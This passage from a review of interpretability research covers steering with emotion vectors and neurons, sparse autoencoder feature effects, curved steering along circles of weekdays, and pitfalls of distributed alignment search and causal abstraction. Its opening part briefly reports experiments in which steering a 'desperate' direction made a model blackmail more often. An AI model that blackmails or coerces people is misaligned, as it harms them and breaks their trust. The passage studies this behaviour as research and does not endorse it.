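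These experiments show that the emotion directions can change a model's decisions as well as its tone, but don't establish which of the three readings is right. Desperate characters in stories often do desperate things, so a model that had learned only this association would also blackmail more when researchers added the "desperate" direction.

A world model would also have to track who is desperate. The vectors alone don't do this, because they respond to whichever emotion matters most for the text at that point, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. The researchers did find separate sets of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, nearly at right angles to each other. This is some evidence that the model tracks whose emotion it is, although neither set is specific to the assistant.

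*Do LLMs “Feel”?* reports finding the neurons and attention heads behind six basic emotions in Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. By adjusting them, the researchers got the model to express the chosen emotion more than 99% of the time, without any instructions about emotion. But changing a reply's emotional tone is easier than changing a decision such as whether to blackmail someone.

### Steering compared with prompting

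Anyone who wants a cheerful reply can also just ask for one, so a useful test of steering is whether it beats a prompt. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well different methods can get a model to bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, explain how it is scored. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept is present (C), how well the answer follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

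score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any grade of 0 makes the score 0, so a method gets no credit for filling a reply with the concept if the result is gibberish. In the original comparison, prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further). Steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse than simpler methods.

Ernst and colleagues steer language models by adjusting a small set of neurons in attention heads across many layers. With about as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, their method scores about as well on AxBench as other recent steering methods. With only 64 neurons, it matches older methods that change whole activations.

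It does better on 12 simpler tasks, such as translating a word into French. On the six that require an answer that isn't already in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B was right 2% of the time without examples or steering. An older steering method reached 57% at its best layer, and the new method reached 89% by adjusting 64 neurons. Across the tasks and models, the new method often did as well as putting ten worked examples in the prompt.

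These results show how much control a few neurons can give, but they show less about how the model normally does the task. The method selected the neurons and their strengths by how much they helped produce the right answers, and directions learned this way can make a concept's ordinary role seem larger than it is.

The neurons' effects also didn't simply add together. For translation into French, the researchers used a linear estimate to find the 16 neurons that should help most, but some of these lowered the correct word's score. The best strength for one neuron could depend on the strength of another.

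### Why steering works for some concepts and not others

Steering results vary between inputs as well as between concepts. Earlier studies that Hoang and colleagues review found that a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. People often take these failures as a sign that no single direction represents the concept.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful direction often exists but is hard to find. For each concept, they used five pairs of opposing prompts on 100 questions and averaged the 500 resulting difference vectors. Averaging works well if the vectors point in similar directions. If one question gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees away from both and shorter than either.

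They call this kind of disagreement between questions granularity. Concepts with higher granularity tended to take more trials to steer well (r = 0.44) and to reach lower scores at their best settings (r = −0.46). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in each measure.

The best layer also differs from concept to concept. The researchers measured how well the difference vectors agreed at the end of the prompt and searched only the 15 layers where they agreed most. This cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average. Benchmarks that use the same layer for every concept, as AxBench does, may therefore underrate steering. But prompting has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of layer.

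Strong steering can also damage the text in ways that the usual checks miss, since they look for repeated phrases and unusual lengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report settings where these checks found no damage even though the vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. They steered Qwen3-1.7B at up to about 60% of the typical activation length, more than ten times the strength used for the blackmail results in the table.

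### Features that don't do what their labels suggest

Researchers often check the label of a sparse autoencoder feature by steering with that feature at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead tried a range of strengths and got some surprising results.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B is most active on text in which an AI says it is only an AI. Without steering, the model wrote such disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about itself. Adding the feature at the highest strength reduced this to 0%, although its label suggests an increase. At half that strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but fewer than half of its replies were fully coherent.

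A feature with a similar label in Google's Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. When the researchers subtracted it, the model stopped writing disclaimers and wrote as a collective "we", and its text stayed coherent. They then screened 50 features in Qwen3-1.7B and found no others that changed the style this cleanly. That doesn't show how rare such features are, because the text was already breaking down at the intervention strengths where its style changed.

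Testing one feature at a time can also hide what several features do together. When the researchers subtracted any one of three features, the model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three at once, the sentences stayed grammatical but had placeholders where the content should have been. A strict check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 replies (about 10%), compared with 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) for random directions that distorted the activations equally. The random directions did a different kind of damage, making the vocabulary about a third less varied.

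Hoang and colleagues tested whether a feature has the same effect every time. They removed the same feature from up to 64 contexts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed:

effect = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

Both runs used the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, so reconstruction errors couldn't explain the difference. If a feature always did the same thing, its effects would point in the same direction in every context.

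The researchers used three kinds of autoencoder to find features involved in facts about cities and countries. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had effects in one consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Among features involved in following patterns in the prompt, such as copying a word, only 3 of 239 had effects in one consistent direction.

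The pattern-following features still affected the model's accuracy. On a task of matching words to labels given in the prompt, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing random sets of similarly active features left it at 94% on average. Their effects probably vary because of the operations they perform. A feature that helps with copying should favour "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car". For such a feature, describing the operation may therefore work better than naming a topic.

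This evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and many features had no clear pattern of effects. But it shows that researchers can't assume a feature will have the same effect in a new context, even when it clearly influences the model's output.

### Do similar concepts have similar effects?

If the clusters reflect how a model uses its concepts, concepts in the same cluster should change the output in similar ways. This often holds for emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues asked a model how it felt and found that adding the concept "loving" also made the words "happy", "proud" and "inspired" more likely. Adding "desperate" did the same for "afraid", "guilty", "angry" and "nervous".

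A concept's cluster doesn't predict how adding the concept affects blackmail. "Desperate" and "sad" are in the same cluster, but adding "desperate" made blackmail more common and adding "sad" made it less common. Adding "happy" also made it less common, even though "happy" is in the most pleasant cluster and "sad" is in the least pleasant.

Two vectors with high cosine similarity can have opposite effects on a behaviour, because cosine similarity takes every dimension into account and the behaviour may depend on only a few. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the second number in an activation. The vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but adding one makes the behaviour more likely and adding the other makes it less likely.

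Ernst and colleagues grouped concepts by the neurons used to steer them. They chose 150 concepts that they could steer well in Gemma 2 9B and found a set of 256 neurons for each. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. Clustering by this measure put 135 concepts into 26 groups and left 15 ungrouped. Most groups had a clear theme, such as personal struggles, science or informal speech.

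Related concepts therefore tend to need similar neurons, even though the method selected those neurons only for their effect on the output. But some overlap is common to nearly all concepts, because 81 neurons appear in more than 80% of the sets. Two sets that share only those 81 have an overlap of 0.19. Shared vocabulary may also contribute, because the search starts from differences between texts with and without a concept, and texts about related concepts use many of the same words.

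How similar two things are also depends on how they are compared. An orange is like a banana in kind but more like a tennis ball in size. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could make models switch between comparing things by kind and by size. They asked people and three models which of two round objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 46 objects. They turned the answers into separate maps for people and for each model, with objects judged similar placed close together. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible.

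When the prompt asked only which object was "most similar", the models' maps matched the human map for kind (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79) better than the human map for size (0.50 to 0.57). Asking for kind or size in words gave more accurate answers than steering did. The steering methods were adding a difference of averages, using sparse autoencoder features (in one model only), and inserting an activation from a prompt with worked examples.

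For kind, prompting also gave maps closer to the human one than steering did, but for size it did not. When the prompt asked the models to judge by size, their maps correlated with the human one at 0.63, 0.54 and 0.34. In two of the three models, the correlation was lower than when the prompt didn't mention size.

Better answers therefore don't guarantee a more human-like map. Researchers build these maps from the models' answers rather than their activations, so the maps can't show whether a model uses an internal layout of sizes to reach those answers. To test that, researchers have to move an activation along the layout and see whether the answer changes to match.

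## Does the model use the shape of a cluster?

Suppose a model reads "What day is four days after Monday?" and researchers replace the part of an activation that represents Monday with the part for Thursday. If the answer changes from Friday to Monday, the model uses that part of the activation. But this doesn't show that the model uses the circle the days lie on. The swap would also work if the days were seven separate points, each with its own learned effect on later layers.

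To test whether the model uses the circle, researchers have to try activations that lie between the days. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, an activation that moves around the circle from Monday to Thursday passes Tuesday and Wednesday. Ordinary steering, as its strength increases, moves the activation between the same two points in a straight line across the inside of the circle, and the midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the centre. If the model uses the circle, the two routes should have different effects on the output even though they start and end in the same places.

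### Circles for days and helices for numbers

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that activations for days and months lie in calendar order around circles. When they replaced a day's representation with a position on the fitted circle, the model's answers changed accordingly.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes number representations as a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while the others trace circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position but differ in the first coordinate. The paper proposes that models add two numbers by combining their rotations, much like adding hours on a clock.

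These interventions show that the fitted circle or helix contains information the model uses. But when the target is one of the seven days, success depends only on getting that day's position right.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 49 questions about weekdays, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", 84 about months, and similar ones about letters and ages. For each question, they recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token, from which the model predicts the answer. They then kept the 64 directions along which these activations varied most.

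They averaged these activations by correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. Then they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average. For days and months, the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the average outputs for the seven days also form a loop. To compare two outputs, p and q, the researchers used the Hellinger distance:

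distance(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance between two outputs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations matched them less well.

In the steering test, researchers took 50 points along each route between two answers, inserted each point into 16 prompts, and averaged the outputs. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

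They measured how unnatural each output was by its distance from the nearest point, q, on the curve of normal outputs:

unnaturalness = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

An output that matches a point on the curve scores 0. The curved route's total score over the 50 points was 2.8 times lower, averaged over the four tasks.

The reverse test started from the outputs. The researchers chose a route along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, and nothing in it rewarded staying close to the activation curve. The paths it found were still closer to that curve than a straight line was, especially for weekdays, months and letters:

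| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total unnaturalness, curved route | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total unnaturalness, straight route | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, fit of the path found to the curve (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
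| Reverse test, fit of a straight line to the curve (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that activations and outputs both reflect the same conceptual organisation, and that steering should follow curves instead of straight lines. They got similar results on grids of words that the model had learned from its prompt.

They also trained a small video network to predict the next frame as a car drives up out of a valley. Steering along a curve of car positions moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line blurred it and then made it jump. This experiment is a useful addition because the car's position is continuous, unlike days of the week.

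### How much of the match is built in?

Some of these results follow from the method. The spline passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so any route along it from Monday to Thursday includes both. If each day's average makes the model name that day, the days will appear in the right order whatever the model does between those points.

The high correlations are also less surprising than they look, because distances along two loops can correlate perfectly even if the loops have different shapes. This happens when the seven days are evenly spaced in the same order on both loops, since Monday and Thursday, for example, are then three steps apart on each. The researchers also interpolated most of the points in the weekday comparison, adding four from the fitted curves between each pair of neighbouring days. The order of the days and months is a finding, since it came from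 the activations, but the researchers supplied the order of the letters and ages.

The choice of layer matters even more. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 of 32 so that the model would have finished computing the concept. At that layer, the activation mostly represents the answer. When activations and outputs are both grouped by correct answer, the curves through them should therefore look similar, even if the model found the answer without using a circle.

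The steering comparison wasn't quite even either. Steering along the curve changed only 64 components of the activation and kept the rest from the prompt. Straight steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which removed other information about the prompt. The 2.8-fold difference therefore reflects both the path taken and how much of the activation was replaced.

The reverse test is harder to explain away, because many different activations could in principle produce the same outputs. But the search covered only 32 of the directions in which the activations for these questions vary most, and the target outputs included the days in between, so it would be natural for the search to end up near those days' averages.

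In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) showed that the spline isn't always the most natural route. They used a second network to learn routes from differences between outputs, without labelling the prompts or deciding in advance whether the concept forms a loop. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, these routes were more natural than straight lines and splines by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but less natural for letters and ages. This comparison is also uneven, because their method replaced the whole activation while the other two changed 64 components. They don't claim that a true smooth curve exists in the model, only that a curve can be a useful approximation.

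### A ring or seven separate states?

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering much earlier in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 2, which leaves the model many more layers to process the change. They fitted the same kind of curve to activations for the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation around the curve in equal steps and measured the change in the output.

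The output changed in jumps, staying nearly the same around each day and changing quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues got the same jumps on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions when they steered the weekday token at layer 2, but steering the answer position at layer 28 gave the smooth change reported before. A smooth change from steering near the output therefore doesn't show that the model treats the circle as continuous.

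They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. For changes along the ring, the effect was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratio was only 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and close to 1 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the regions where changes have little effect extend inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

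If the gaps between days mean something, some text should produce activations in those gaps. Text about the time of day was the best candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "early" shifts a day's activation slightly towards the day before and "late" shifts it slightly towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

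In a clearer test, the researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Changes of the same size along a separate direction for early versus late moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents time of day, but separately from the circle of days.

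Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew, instead of around the ring. When the days were two or three apart, they formed two groups, each in line with one of the days. (For adjacent days, the groups were too close to separate.)

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. When the researchers put each day in turn into the same text and subtracted the average, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, and the days formed seven distinct clusters.

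Gupta and colleagues therefore favour the view that the model represents weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also an easy case for their view because there are only seven. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might give a different result. Bhalla and colleagues report that outputs change smoothly when they steer between colours and between temperatures at layer 19 of the same Llama model, but they didn't look for jumps the way Gupta and colleagues did.

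### Six months after August

Seven separate states could still be useful for calculation if they lie on a circle. A model could find the day three days after Wednesday by rotating Wednesday's position three sevenths of the way around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B works this way and found that it adds ordinary numbers instead. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

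They first used interchange interventions to find where the addition happens. When they took October from "six months after October" and inserted it into "two months after April" just before the MLP in layer 18, the model answered December almost every time. After that MLP, the same swap usually failed, but swapping the answer worked, so the model had combined the month and the offset by then. Yet they couldn't reliably find a calendar circle at the position of the answer until layers 22 to 25.

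Next, the researchers moved activations between different kinds of problem. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". When they moved the result of a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high (114 instead of 14), and never named a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a calendar circle.

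For month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the intervention still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

The sums do use circles, but they are circles for numbers. The number n has this position on a circle with period T:

( cos(2πn / T), sin(2πn / T) )

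The number 14 is in the same place as 4 when the period is 10, as 4 and 9 when the period is 5, and as every other even number when the period is 2. Longer periods separate numbers that shorter ones put in the same place. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which fit decimal numbers but not the 12 months of the year or the 7 days of the week.

They trained probes for these circles only on addition problems, then used the probes to change sums in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Changing a sum from 7 to 6 should change July to June, and the answers generally moved to match the new sums. This is strong evidence that the model uses the number circles, because the probes weren't fitted to these questions. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

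The model's addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron's response repeats with one of the periods. One with a period of 10, for example, responds to both 06:00 and 16:00.

The circle at layer 28 appears after the addition, which explains why it can match the outputs so well without being how the model calculates the answer. The calendar circle may still help to convert 14 to February, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse. They studied only one model. They also tested only questions that involve counting forwards, so the model might use the circle for other questions, such as how many months separate July from September.

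### What sparse autoencoders capture on a curve

Researchers knew to look for circles of days and months. To find shapes they haven't thought of, they can start from the features of a sparse autoencoder, but each feature is a single direction, so one feature can't represent a whole circle.

Such features can rebuild a circle in two simple ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of features covers the whole shape. For example, four features that point up, down, left and right can combine to produce any point on the circle. Opposite directions need separate features because a feature can only add to an activation, never subtract from it. In the second, which they call tiling, each feature covers one part of the circle, such as a single weekday. Tiling can use fewer features at a time, which training rewards.

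They trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping features shared each curve, far more than its dimensions required. Different features were strongest near different weekdays. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

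The autoencoders can therefore reproduce a position on the curve quite accurately, but they don't show that the features belong together or what order they come in. Separate features for Monday and Tuesday, for example, don't indicate that the two days are neighbours. Steering with one feature doesn't follow the curve either, because strengthening the Monday feature pushes the activation further out in Monday's direction rather than around towards Tuesday.

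Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the features back into groups by looking at which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. This worked better than comparing the features' directions, which failed because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The activity patterns recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still consider the method an unreliable workaround, since many features respond to several things.

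Whether fragmentation is a fault depends on what the model does. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays are seven separate states, one feature per day describes them well. Separate features would describe the car's position in the video network poorly, because the points in between matter there.

### Looking for belief simplices

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for a different shape, the belief simplex. This is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a similar shape with more corners, in which each corner stands for one possible hidden state behind the text. An activation's position in the simplex gives the probability of each state, so a corner means certainty about one state and the centre means all states are equally likely.

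Earlier researchers had found such shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states. Levinson looked for them in Google's Gemma 2 9B, where nobody knows the states in advance. He grouped the 16,384 features of an autoencoder by their directions and fitted simplices to the activations that each group produces. Thirteen groups looked promising. For comparison, he also grouped the features at random, and three of these null clusters passed the geometric screening too.

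A group of features can form a triangle without representing a mixture of states, for instance if each feature covers a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of the 13 real clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior. None of the null clusters passed in the reported figures, although a caption mentions a null cluster that did.

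Three null clusters are too few for a firm comparison, even though none passed. If null clusters passed at the same rate as real ones, all three would still fail about a quarter of the time. A position also combines several features, so it could predict better than any single feature without representing a probability.

The second test steered the model towards a corner and used another language model to judge whether the text changed as expected. Eight real clusters had clear enough labels for this test, and they scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The null clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, so for most real clusters the steering scores are little evidence that the model uses the cluster's shape.

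One cluster of six features did well on both tests and had the highest steering score, 0.419. Its corners seem to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in text without steering. The cluster's advantage in prediction also disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture of states should matter most. The clear effects were between the third-person and first-person corners, and a single direction, rather than a triangle, could represent that contrast.

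## When can a successful intervention mislead?

When researchers change an activation and get the answer they predicted, they have shown that the change is enough to produce that answer. This doesn't establish that the model produces it the same way on ordinary text, which is usually the conclusion they want to draw. For example, Levinson's randomly grouped features steered Gemma about as well as most of the real clusters did.

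### A pathway that ordinary text doesn't use

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second affects the output but is 0 for every ordinary input. One input gives (0, 0) and another gives (2, 0). Copying the whole activation from the second input into the first doesn't change the output, because the second number is still 0.

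Suppose we now copy only the part that lies along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the inputs, (2, 0), extends 1.41 along v, so the new activation is 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). The second number is now 1, which neither input produces, and the output changes.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, v combines a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary. The swap makes v appear to carry the difference between the inputs to the output, but v doesn't do this on ordinary inputs.

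They found a likely case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the person giving someone a bottle of milk, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute very little.

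To look for the signal, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it gives the answers a hypothesis predicts. Here, the swap should make the model prefer "John". The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would remove the preference entirely:

| Swapped part of the layer 8 MLP activation | Reduction in preference |
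|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that doesn't | 0% |

Swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct preference, while swapping one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. This can easily happen in an MLP because at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of this activation have no effect on the MLP's output.

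Makelov and colleagues do accept one direction that DAS found, in the residual stream after layer 8, as faithful to the model's computation, partly because it fits what was already known about the attention heads. Intervening on this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% when they kept only the part that affects the next matrix's output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a correct explanation. They used Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which stores an input x as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Swapping the third number, which carries the signal, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But if the test first removes the part of the third number's direction that can't affect the output,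 the swap gives only 1.8, so the correct direction looks like an illusion.

The result depends on whether one rescales the remaining part of the direction. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length. If one rescales it to length 1, the swap gives 5 and the correct direction passes, but the illusory direction passes too, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

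Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping the MLP direction changed the model's actual choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. In their own work on the language model Alpaca, the figure was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection in their paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component matters if swapping it removes half of a preference, even if that swap alone can't reverse the choice.

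The deeper disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, which is reasonable if the claim is about what the network could do. But the −8% result counts against the claim that this MLP passes the order of the names to later layers, because that swap includes everything the MLP ordinarily contributes. The MLP might contain two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, since nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

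### When a part has more effect than the whole

A direction can also exaggerate an effect that is real. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from a formula for the effect of copying the part of an activation along a direction d of length 1:

effect ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two activations, and w is how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. The formula is a first-order estimate, so it treats the output as changing linearly with the activation. By this estimate, copying the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ.

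If Δ = (3, 1) and w = (0, 2), copying the whole activation has an effect of 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. Copying along the best single direction, about (0.58, 0.81), changes the activation by (1.5, 2.08) and has an effect of about 4.16. The effect is larger because the output depends only on the second number, which rises by 2.08 although the two inputs differ there by only 1. The rest of the difference, (1.5, −1.08), has an effect of −2.16, which brings the total to 2.

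A part can therefore have more effect than the whole without isolating the concept any better. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, and its advantage depends on the angle θ between them:

largest effect / effect of the whole = ½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ)

In the example, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the effect of the whole falls to zero, but the best direction still has an effect, as with the dormant pathway above.

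DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting with the final activation, from which the model computes its answer. Copying that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. For the directions that DAS found, each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large.

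They then changed only the objective, so that training penalised any departure from the effect of replacing the input. DAS started from the same random directions and ended a median of 3% away from that effect, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

The researchers compared DAS with copying whole activations earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position in six smaller models. DAS had significantly more effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a film review containing "I cherished it". At "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole activation from a review of the opposite sentiment had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, while copying only along the DAS direction had 86%. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when the researchers kept later attention patterns as they were in the original run. The learned direction had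 worked mainly by changing how much later tokens attended to that word.

Changing the training objective for DAS helped here too, but only when the target was the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. DAS then came close to matching that effect. When the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS still had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at most places.

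Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to this. If the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the whole activation has no positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

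They also recommend repeating each measurement with attention patterns held fixed.

A direction isn't necessarily wrong if it has more effect than the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues accepted a residual-stream direction with an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Comparing these effects also can't show which concept is responsible, because copying a whole activation copies every concept in it.

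Directions that researchers make by subtracting averages, like the emotion vectors, are less prone to this problem because they aren't trained to produce a large effect. In most of the tasks, swapping along such directions had about as much effect as swapping the whole activation. But this result may not carry over to adding a vector at a chosen strength.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

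Researchers often use swaps to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For the names task, the algorithm might compute whether the repeated name came first or second, then use that to choose the answer. If changing this intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect as the matching swap in the network, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

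The swap requires a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. DAS normally uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the mapping is unrestricted, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always give different activations and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer. Each activation therefore identifies its input, so a complicated enough mapping can work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The intervention can then succeed even if the algorithm is only in the mapping and not in the network.

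This also happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the names task. After the swaps, the models gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time. With linear mappings, the match improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

Restricting mappings to linear ones therefore avoids the worst of the problem, but it assumes that models represent concepts linearly, which is often what researchers want to find out. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new cases. The flexible mapping failed when the researchers tested it on names that weren't used in training. They think such tests should be central, but the mappings generalised to unseen examples in other experiments, so passing an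 easy test isn't enough.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of mapping as part of the claim, and says the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. It also gives three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition is useful in practice because mistakes can be evidence for what a state represents. For example, a network might sometimes wrongly treat two different faces as having the same expression and answer accordingly.

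Even linear mappings can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) considered an absurd rule in which English verbs agree with the subject's gender: "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". A normal model doesn't follow this rule, but it may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. With a mapping that ties the two directions together, a swap from "man" to "woman" would produce "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

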